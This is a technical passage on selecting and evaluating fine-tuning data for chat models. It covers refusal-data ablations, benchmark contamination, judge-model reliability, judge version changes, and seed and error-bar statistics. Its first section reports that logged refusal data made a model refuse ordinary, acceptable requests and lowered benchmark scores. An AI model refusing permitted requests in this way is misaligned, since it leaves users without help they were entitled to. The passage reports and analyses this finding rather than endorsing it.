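Some developers argue that refusals make a model less capable. Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, combined conversations from their chatbot app with a public dataset, Guanaco. They then removed what they called aligned answers, in which the assistant was reluctant to give the information requested. This took out about a third of the data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on both versions:

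| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with refusals | Trained without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The model trained without refusals did better on all four tests, with relative gains that the team puts at 4% to 33%. The 33% gain is on HumanEval, where the model solved 20 problems instead of 15. MMLU and DROP have many more questions, so the gains of 3.7 and 5.5 points on those tests are better evidence of a real difference.

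It is less clear that the refusals were responsible, because the team did not compare this result with removing a random third of the data. Training itself seems to have damaged some skills. Training for more than one pass lowered quality, and even the model trained without refusals scored below the original LLaMA 2 on HumanEval and DROP. A shorter run could therefore have done less harm whatever data it left out, although one would normally expect less data to make a model worse. The team also ran no safety benchmark, so its results do not show how much protection the model lost.

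Lambert and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They call safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest of their mixture, meaning it has little effect on other skills. In their experiment, removing the safety data slightly lowered scores on HumanEval and DROP, the two tests on which LLaMA 2 had improved most in relative terms without refusals.

The two studies differ partly in the kind of data they used. Bekbayev and colleagues removed refusals that had accumulated in chat logs, and observed that many of the refused prompts were not inappropriate. Training on those refusals teaches a model to turn down ordinary requests. Lambert and colleagues chose their safety data deliberately and included contrasting examples to discourage the model from refusing safe requests.

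The amount of safety data may matter even more. Refusals were about a third of the data in the 2023 study, while safety data was 12% of the Tülu 3 mixture. In the *Olmo 3* add-one test it was probably half, and the HumanEval score fell sharply even though the safety datasets were largely the same as in Tülu 3. All three results are consistent with the idea that a moderate share of well-chosen safety data does little harm to other skills, while a very large share weakens them. None of the three experiments tested this directly by varying the share while holding the total amount of data constant.

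The measurement also differs. Lambert and colleagues counted a HumanEval problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed, so a model that had become somewhat less reliable at code, or that occasionally refused, could still score well. The other two teams' scores are consistent with one attempt per problem, which would make such a decline easier to see.

### Effects that reverse with more data or more training

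Early research on mixtures suggested that combining sources could help or hurt a model depending on the amount of data. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, Code Alpaca and ShareGPT, both separately and all together. They used the full datasets or a fraction of them, down to 1/256.

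With very little data, combining the sources generally gave better results than using a single one. With the full datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on all three skills when trained on the combination. The shift occurred between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. One explanation is that any practice in following instructions helps a model that has seen few examples, but once it has plenty, unrelated examples add little and may reduce its specialization.

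The team then kept all the mathematics and code data and varied the amount of ShareGPT. Mathematics scores barely changed, but code scores fluctuated. The team suspected that the cause was code in ShareGPT written in a different style, and that similar sources interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones do. If so, the loss in mathematics from mixing all three sources may have come from the code data rather than the chats. *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorted instruction data into academic tasks, code and general chat, and likewise found that some types helped particular uses and harmed others.

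These studies used older models, but they point to a risk in any small add-one test. The final Instruct mixture for *Olmo 3* had about 2.15 million prompts, more than 20 times as many as the base used to test its parts. A source that helps when data is scarce may not help in the full mixture, or may even do harm. A developer can check for this by running the most important comparisons at two sizes and seeing whether the effects shrink.

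Later training stages can reverse an effect too. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports on a model that handles several kinds of media. SFT on multiple-choice questions alone gave an average score of 39.9, and mixing in open-ended questions raised it to 44.0. After the same reinforcement learning, however, the model trained only on multiple-choice questions scored 49.4, while the one trained on the mixture scored 46.3. Mixing in general reasoning data similarly raised the score by 3.5 points after SFT but lowered it by 1.5 after reinforcement learning.

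This result comes from one model on a specialized task, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. But for a chat model that will go through reinforcement learning, it is a good reason to train with at least the two best mixtures through the final stage before choosing one.

### Keeping the training budget equal

Removing a source changes both what the model trains on and how much. When Lambert and colleagues removed the mathematics group, the mixture shrank by 36%. They also trained on random samples of the whole mixture and found that average scores generally rose with the amount of data, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. The TruthfulQA score rose by 2.1 points when they removed the persona group. This could be because of something in that data or because the mixture was 30% smaller.

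A random control separates these explanations. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) tested this on a model that takes images and text, pairing each removal of a data category with a run that dropped the same number of examples at random. Removing a category hurt the skill it supplied more than random removal did. The difference was clearest on questions about scanned documents, after the team removed the data that teaches the model to read text in images. The design requires one extra run per source, or one per group of similarly sized sources.

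Another option is to replace the removed source with more data from the others. This tests whether the source is better than its replacement, which is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed amount of training compute. Plain removal suits a developer who can train on more data and wants to know whether a source is worth the extra compute.

Add-one experiments also require a choice about whether to keep the total number of examples constant. The SFT tests for *Olmo 3* let the total grow, but for the later DPO stage the team also ran a version with a constant total. It combined 50,000 examples from the base mixture with 50,000 from one domain, and the baseline was 100,000 base examples. Increasing the share of code prompts this way unexpectedly lowered code scores. The team suggests that at this stage the contrast between the two answers in each pair matters more than the subject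 of the prompt.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test for data used between pretraining and SFT. The trials use smaller models and shorter runs, and each takes half its data from the existing mixture and half from the new source. Such a large share makes effects easier to detect, including harmful ones. But most sources would make up far less of a final mixture, so a source that fails this test could still be useful in a small amount.

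Two mixtures with the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text. In an early baseline mixture for SmolLM3, Hugging Face included 835 examples from s1k-1.1, a set of long reasoning solutions. They made up 0.9% of the examples but 10.8% of the tokens. Replacing them with 835 short everyday conversations would remove about a tenth of the training text. Hugging Face therefore advises balancing mixtures by tokens.

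Even the token count does not settle how much influence each source has, because training software can weight examples in different ways. Suppose a batch has two examples with $n_1$ and $n_2$ answer tokens, and total losses of $l_1$ and $l_2$. Two common ways to combine them are

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

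An answer of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100 if the training loss weights every token equally, but the same if it weights every answer equally. Lambert and colleagues found that widely used software switched from equal weight per token to equal weight per answer when it processed a batch in several parts to save memory, so a developer could change the influence of every long-answer source without changing the data. The researchers switched to summing the loss over all tokens, which weights tokens equally and generally gave better results on their early mixtures. Two ablation runs are comparable only if they use the same weighting.

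### Test questions in the training data

A source can also raise a score because it contains the test's own questions. The source will then look helpful in an ablation, since the model scores higher with it than without it, but the model may have memorized the answers instead of learning a skill.

To find such overlap, Lambert and colleagues looked for shared 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. They compared only the prompts, because developers often regenerate the answers in a dataset. They counted a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lay within 8-grams that also appeared in a single training example. They treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test, which for HumanEval means at least four of its 164 problems.

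Many popular datasets failed this check:

| Dataset | Test | Share of test questions that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| DaringAnteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) | Do-Anything-Now (safety) | 54.0% |

Logged chats are particularly likely to contain test questions, since people paste benchmarks into chatbots. In the 2023 comparison of single datasets, the model trained on ShareGPT had the best AlpacaEval score, but it had been trained on some of the same prompts. The overlap does not explain that result, because the judge scores open-ended answers and there is no answer key to memorize.

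Cleaning a dataset often removes little of it. The examples that matched tests made up 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca and 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR. Lambert and colleagues dropped every dataset that was contaminated with the tests they had reserved for the final evaluation. If a dataset overlapped only with their development tests, they dropped all of it when that did not much affect performance, and otherwise removed just the matching examples. Scores fell slightly after several rounds of this, as expected if some of the earlier gains had come from overlap.

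Developers should check the sources for test questions before running ablations, because leave-one-out ablation can miss contamination. If two sources contain the same questions from a test, removing either one leaves those questions in the mixture, so the score hardly changes. Each source then appears to have little effect on that test, although together they may be inflating the score.

The 8-gram check catches near-copies, such as a mathematics problem with different numbers, but can miss a thoroughly reworded question. Lambert and colleagues tried comparing texts by meaning instead, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. The 8-gram check also produces false alarms. To reduce them, *Olmo 3* used the same basic method with additional rules to ignore stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols.

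No overlap check would catch data written to match the design of a test. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write their persona instruction-following examples around the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses. The prompts are new, so they are not contamination in the usual sense, but they train the model on the same types of constraint that the test uses. The 19.2-point effect on IFEval may therefore overstate how much the model improved at following instructions in general. A second test with different constraints is useful for this reason, and the team reserved one, IFEval-OOD, which it did not look at during development.

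## How a judge model scores a chat model

A rule can check that an answer ends in 18 or has three paragraphs, but answers to most chat requests can't be checked this way. For example, there are many good answers to a question about how to raise a problem with a landlord. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so a good answer that uses different words gets a low score. People can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive, particularly when a developer has to compare 16 models from a leave-one-out test.

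*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a strong language model instead of people to judge chat models' answers. Its results also showed how much tests with checkable answers miss. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on Alpaca raised its MMLU score only from 47.0 to 48.1, but raised its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the judge, from 2.61 to 4.53 out of 10.

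A judge-scored test such as MT-Bench can miss gains that show up on other tests. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. A set of conversations with 77 times as many tokens brought the scores to 6.00 and 47.1, so the extra data barely changed the MT-Bench score but added nearly ten points on MMLU.

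### MT-Bench step by step

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two parts, and the second usually builds on the first. In one writing question, the chat model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In one mathematics question, it must find the value of $4x^3 - 9x - 14$ at $x = 2$, which is 0, and then find a value of $x$ that makes the expression 0.

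The model answers both parts, and the judge grades each answer separately. The judge's prompt tells it to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation, then give a grade from 1 to 10 in double square brackets so that software can find the number. For the second part, the judge sees the whole conversation but grades only the second answer. The team had tried splitting the conversation across two prompts, but the judge then had trouble finding the earlier answer.

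Suppose a chat model has to explain to a ten-year-old why the moon seems to change shape. It answers, "The Earth's shadow covers part of the moon, and the shadow moves during the month." A good verdict from the judge model might be, "The answer is short and easy for a child to follow, but it is wrong. The phases depend on how much of the moon's sunlit side we can see. Rating: 3." A judge that missed the mistake might give the same answer an 8, because one grade covers both clarity and accuracy.

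The final score is the average of all 160 grades, where $g_{q,t}$ is the grade for part $t$ of question $q$:

$$\text{MT-Bench score} = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{q=1}^{80}\sum_{t=1}^{2} g_{q,t}$$

Each category supplies 20 of the grades. If removing a mathematics source lowers every mathematics grade by two points, the final score falls by only 0.25, and an equal gain in writing would cancel the loss. A developer checking whether a source does harm therefore needs the category averages as well as the final score.

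Mathematics needs special treatment because the answers a judge is grading can mislead it. In one example, the correct total for a customer's books was $280, and the two models answered $115 and $295. GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but as the judge it added 100, 90 and 90, got 295 and declared the second answer correct. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge ten mathematics questions, with the two answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials.

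Telling the judge to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6 in 20, though the judge often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The best method was to have GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the models' answers, then include its solution in the judge's prompt. This reduced the failures to 3, but GPT-4's solution can also be wrong.

### Single grades, comparisons and reference answers

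MT-Bench's standard score uses single-answer grading, in which the judge sees one model's answer at a time. This limits the amount of grading when there are many models, because each needs to be graded only once. However, two answers of somewhat different quality often get the same whole-number grade.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal smaller differences, but comparing 16 models with one another takes 120 pairings. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie.

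On the first part of MT-Bench questions, GPT-4's single grades and pairwise verdicts gave the same winner 97% of the time when neither method produced a tie. With ties counted, the two methods agreed only 70% of the time.

Either method can include a reference answer, which is most useful when a question has a correct answer that is hard to recognize with a rule. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3*, a judge model rewards chat answers with scores from 0 to 1. It uses a reference answer where one exists and scores responses to open-ended requests without one.

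### AlpacaEval's win rate

AlpacaEval avoids the growing number of pairings by comparing every model with the same opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the method. It has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people asked an online demonstration of the Alpaca model. The tested model and a fixed reference model both answer each instruction, and the judge sees the two answers in random order. It then gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average:

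$$\text{win rate}(m) = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} f(z_i^m, z_i^b, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction, $z_i^m$ and $z_i^b$ are the answers from the tested model $m$ and the reference model $b$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. If the probabilities on three instructions were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the win rate would be 50%. A model compared with itself also gets 50%.

A win rate can only be interpreted if the opponent is known. The LLaMA model that Wang and colleagues trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time on the original AlpacaEval, where the opponent was an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. On that version, Anthropic's far stronger Claude 2.1 won only 15.7% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model won 2.6%.

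Using a fixed opponent is also an indirect way to compare two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. If both lose badly to GPT-4 Turbo on most instructions, it is hard to tell from those instructions which checkpoint is better. Once a developer has narrowed the choice to two mixtures, it makes sense to have the judge directly compare answers from the models trained on them.

### How often judges agree with people

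The case for judge models rests largely on the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with people. Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the MT-Bench questions from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a random question. The results for the first part of each question were:

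| Who is compared | Agreement with ties counted | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| GPT-4 (single grades) and a person | 60% | 1,280 | 85% | 739 |
| Two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| Random verdicts | 33% | – | 50% | – |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so replacing a human judge with GPT-4 seemed to lose little. But the widely quoted agreement rate of over 80% excludes the 36% of pairwise votes in which GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, or GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed. Judging by the numbers, GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of those votes.

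Leaving out ties can make an unreliable judge look good. The team also tested judges on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters 83% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties counted, GPT-3.5 agreed 54% of the time and GPT-4 64%. GPT-3.5 reached a clear verdict less often, and the 83% excludes the cases where it didn't reach one.

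When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the team showed them GPT-4's verdict. People considered the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4's explanations may have included details that people had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

Newer judges do only a little better on the same kind of data. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, agreeing with the human labels 71.0% of the time with ties counted. Disagreement among people probably limits how high this number can go. A detailed scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and a second comparison with the answers in the opposite order together raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, to 69.5%.

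### Why similar checkpoints are harder to compare

The six models in the 2023 study varied widely in quality. GPT-4 scored 8.99 on MT-Bench and LLaMA 13B scored 2.61, and almost anyone could tell their answers apart. For each pair of models, Zheng and colleagues plotted agreement between GPT-4 and people against the gap in win rates. Excluding ties, agreement rose from about 70% for the pairs with the smallest gap to nearly 100% for those with the largest.

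Two checkpoints that differ by one source share a base model and most of their training data, so their answers are probably more alike than those of most pairs in the study. The overall 85% is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would compare them, and even 70% may be too high.

If people and a judge model never declare ties and disagree on 15% of prompts, the win rates they give a chat model can differ by up to 15 points. When Lambert and colleagues removed one group of sources at a time from the Tülu 3 mixture, the largest effect on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.9 points. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could therefore be wrong about an effect of that size.

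A judge model's errors matter most when they favor one checkpoint. Suppose people prefer checkpoint A on 55% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time whichever checkpoint they prefer. The judge will choose A on 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52% of prompts, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin.

Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 55% of prompts and model B's on the other 45%. If the judge agrees with them on 65% of the first group and 76% of the second, overall agreement is 70%. But the judge chooses A on only 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.24 = 47% of prompts, so it ranks B first. Using more prompts would not correct this error. It can easily arise in data selection, because a new source may change the length or style of a model's answers as well as their quality.

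Rankings of whole models have a similar weakness. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena across 38 models, or 0.98 after adjusting for answer length. Those models ranged from weak to very strong, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. AlpacaEval can still rank stronger models in the wrong order. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports an AlpacaEval win rate of 52.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 32.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet Chatbot Arena ranked Gemini 41st and Claude 18th. Adjusting for length narrowed the gap in win rates, but Gemini still scored higher.

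A judge that does well on easy comparisons may do badly on hard ones. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using the judge prompt from the Arena-Hard test, scored only 56.6%. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among judges on MT-Bench but nineteenth on JudgeBench. Swapping the two answers also changed most judges' verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, though it changed those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less often.

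The best way to check the judge is to use answers from the developer's own checkpoints. People can compare a sample of these answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and the developer can then see whether the judge tends to favor one checkpoint when it disagrees with the people.

### Where these tests stand now

MT-Bench no longer separates strong models well, at least with some judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges grade the same answers from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The average grades were:

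| Judge | Average MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.64 |

With Gemini as the judge, the average model scores less than half a point below a perfect score, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average is more than two points below. The judge therefore affects how saturated the test is, although a stricter judge is not necessarily better at telling good answers apart. The absolute grades may differ from those of the standard test because Ayyagari showed the judges the second answer in each conversation without the first part of that conversation.

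A small model may still score low enough after SFT for MT-Bench to be useful. Researchers now also use the test to study judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), for example, five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the questions and grade one another's answers.

AlpacaEval 2 has played a larger part in recent published data experiments. *Tülu 3* and *Olmo 3* both used it to measure chat ability when testing data sources. The *Olmo 3* team replaced the original GPT-4 Turbo judge with GPT-4.1, which was cheaper and, in the team's view, more reliable. This is sensible for comparing new mixtures with one another, but the scores are not comparable with those from the original judge.

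Arena-Hard is a more demanding alternative. Its first version has 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compares the model's answer to each with one from an early version of GPT-4. The original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, first wrote its own answer to the prompt and then chose among five verdicts, according to *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running such tests. WildBench also uses real requests, but they come from the WildChat logs, so a developer testing WildChat as a source of training data should treat WildBench scores with caution.

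A benchmark's name does not fully specify the test. In *SLDR* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval score comes from GPT-4o grading answers to 104 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with no reference model and no win rate. *JudgeArena* runs Arena-Hard with a different scoring method by default and warns that its numbers are not comparable with the published leaderboard. A usable result includes the judge's name and version, the judge's prompt, the questions and any reference model.

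### When the judge changes

Many published scores can no longer be reproduced because the judge models are no longer available. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 version that supplied Arena-Hard's reference answers. The GPT-4 Turbo version that originally judged Arena-Hard is listed under both that date and 23 October 2026, when OpenAI planned to shut down the last versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, the replacement judge in *Olmo 3*, on 14 January 2027.

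Losing a judge model is worse than losing a reference model, because the reference model's saved answers can still be used but a lost judge cannot grade new answers. A developer who uses an open-weight judge can avoid losing it by keeping a copy.

Even a small version change in the judge model can alter the scores. Ayyagari found that the average MT-Bench grade for the same answers was 0.69 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who graded last month's checkpoint with the older version and this month's with the newer one could easily blame the drop on a new dataset. On Arena-Hard, the two versions also ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order.

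Adding a constant to the old scores does not always correct for a change in judge version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of that change was a general shift in the scores, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% still changed.

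Replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 harmed the scoring much more. The newer judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the same judge could still distinguish good from bad when reviewing code. These results may not carry over to chat answers, but they show that an average score can look reasonable even when the judge gives nearly every item the same score.

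Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality before relying on it. The test should check whether the scores still vary, whether the ranking of the items has changed, and whether the average score has changed. If only the average has changed, the developer can recalibrate the old scores, but if the ranking has changed, the developer needs to regrade the old answers.

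When the judge changes during a dataset ablation, it is usually simplest to regrade every checkpoint's saved answers with the new judge. Grading sixteen models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions requires 12,880 comparisons. At the $0.001 to $0.015 per comparison that Soumik reports for two judges, this would cost roughly $13 to $190, far less than retraining even one of the larger models.

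## How large a difference must be before it counts

Two training runs on the same mixture produce slightly different models with different scores. A source with no effect will therefore seem to help or hurt a little in almost any ablation. Before acting on a measured difference, a developer has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Four sources of chance variation

The training seed sets the order of the examples and any random starting values, so a new seed produces a different model. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer a question well once and badly the next time. A judge model can give the same answer a 7 on one call and an 8 on another. The test questions are also a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have written, and the other model might score higher on a different set.

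Each kind of variation needs its own kind of repetition. Suppose a developer trains two mixtures with $R$ seeds each, gives every model the same $n$ questions, samples $K$ answers per question and has the judge grade each answer $J$ times. The variance of the measured difference between the mixtures is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{RK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{RKJ}\right)$$

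Here $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance of one mixture's average score across seeds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{question}}$ is the variance of the true difference between the mixtures across questions. The last two terms are the variation that sampling and grading add on a single question. Repeated grading shrinks only the judge term. Sampling more answers per question shrinks both the answer and judge terms, and adding questions shrinks every term in the brackets. Only more training runs shrink the seed term. Repeating any of these steps does not remove a judge's systematic preference for one style of answer.

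Sampling several answers to each question is often worthwhile because it reduces the noise in a model's score. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. When both models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. On such a test, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

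Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to reduce noise with less computation than resampling. This is because a lower temperature changes the model's behavior and can turn variation among answers to the same question into variation between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

### How much the training seed matters

Lambert and colleagues trained their final Tülu 3 mixture with several seeds:

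| Model | Average score for each seed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 0.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 2.6 |

Removing one group of sources from the 8-billion-parameter model's mixture lowered its average score by 1.2 to 2.1 points. These drops are at least four times the range between seeds, so the seed is unlikely to explain them. They are probably slightly overstated, though, because they were measured from a full-mixture score of 60.1, which equals the best of the five seeds, and the team does not give the seeds of the ablated runs. Measured from the five-seed average of 59.9, the drops are 1.0 to 1.9 points.

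At 70 billion parameters, the range of scores across seeds is larger than any of those effects. If removing WildChat also lowered the larger model's score by 1.2 points, a single pair of runs could easily show no loss, or even a gain.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. When accuracy failed to rise, they built five more training corpora before checking how much scores varied between runs. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points either way, did not reflect this variation because it leaves out differences between training runs.

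They also calculate how many seeds each mixture would need. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, the number is about

$$R \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take 11 runs per mixture, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take 40, neither of which was feasible. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model, whose three scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, detecting a 1.2-point effect would take about 26 runs per mixture, at 3,200 GPU-hours per run. At 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is only 0.13, and one run of each mixture would be enough to detect the same effect. These figures are rough because a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by a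 factor of two.

In both sets of three, one run scored well below the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their training occasionally goes wrong, rather than the scores scattering evenly around an average. If this is common, a harmless source tested with only one run could look very harmful because that run went wrong. A surprisingly large drop in score is a good reason to repeat the run before discarding the source.

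Seeds affect other measurements as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. There is also no good seed to standardize on. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds across two collections of language tasks and found none that was consistently best, although many people believe 42 is a good choice.

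### Error bars on a difference

A developer can estimate the noise from questions, answers and grading without any new training. The method is to subtract one model's score from the other's on every question, giving differences $d_1, \dots, d_n$ with average $\bar d$. The standard error, which measures how far $\bar d$ typically lies from the true difference, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

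A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\bar d$. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level, which means two equally good models would show a gap this large in at most about one comparison in twenty.

Suppose two checkpoints answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the differences between their grades on each question have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the mean difference is 1.5 / √80 = 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.33 on either side. A gain of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, but a gain of 0.4 probably isn't.

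Pairing the scores by question makes this interval much narrower. Some questions are hard for both checkpoints and others are easy for both, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

If each checkpoint's grades have a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the difference without pairing is 4 + 4 = 8. With pairing, the variance in the example is 1.5² = 2.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of grades. Without pairing, the interval would be ±0.62, and a developer would need about 284 questions to match the paired result. Checkpoints that differ by one source tend to score poorly on the same questions, so pairing helps more with them than with unrelated models.

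MT-Bench produces 160 grades, two for each question, and the developer should average each pair before calculating the standard error. A model that misunderstands the first part of a question will often do badly on the second, so the two grades are not independent. If they were perfectly correlated, treating all 160 as separate results would shrink the standard error to 0.12 without adding any information. Miller found that ignoring such groups on DROP, where many questions share a passage, made the standard error about a third of its proper size.

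Even the paired interval may be slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the normal approximation behind the 1.96 works for thousands of questions but understates the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred. Bootstrapping, which resamples the questions, is a popular alternative. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that most bootstrap intervals were also too narrow below 100 questions, and recommends other methods for each type of score.

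On checkable tests, pairing and repeated answers together make much smaller differences detectable. Wang gives these figures for two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems:

| Method | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
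| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

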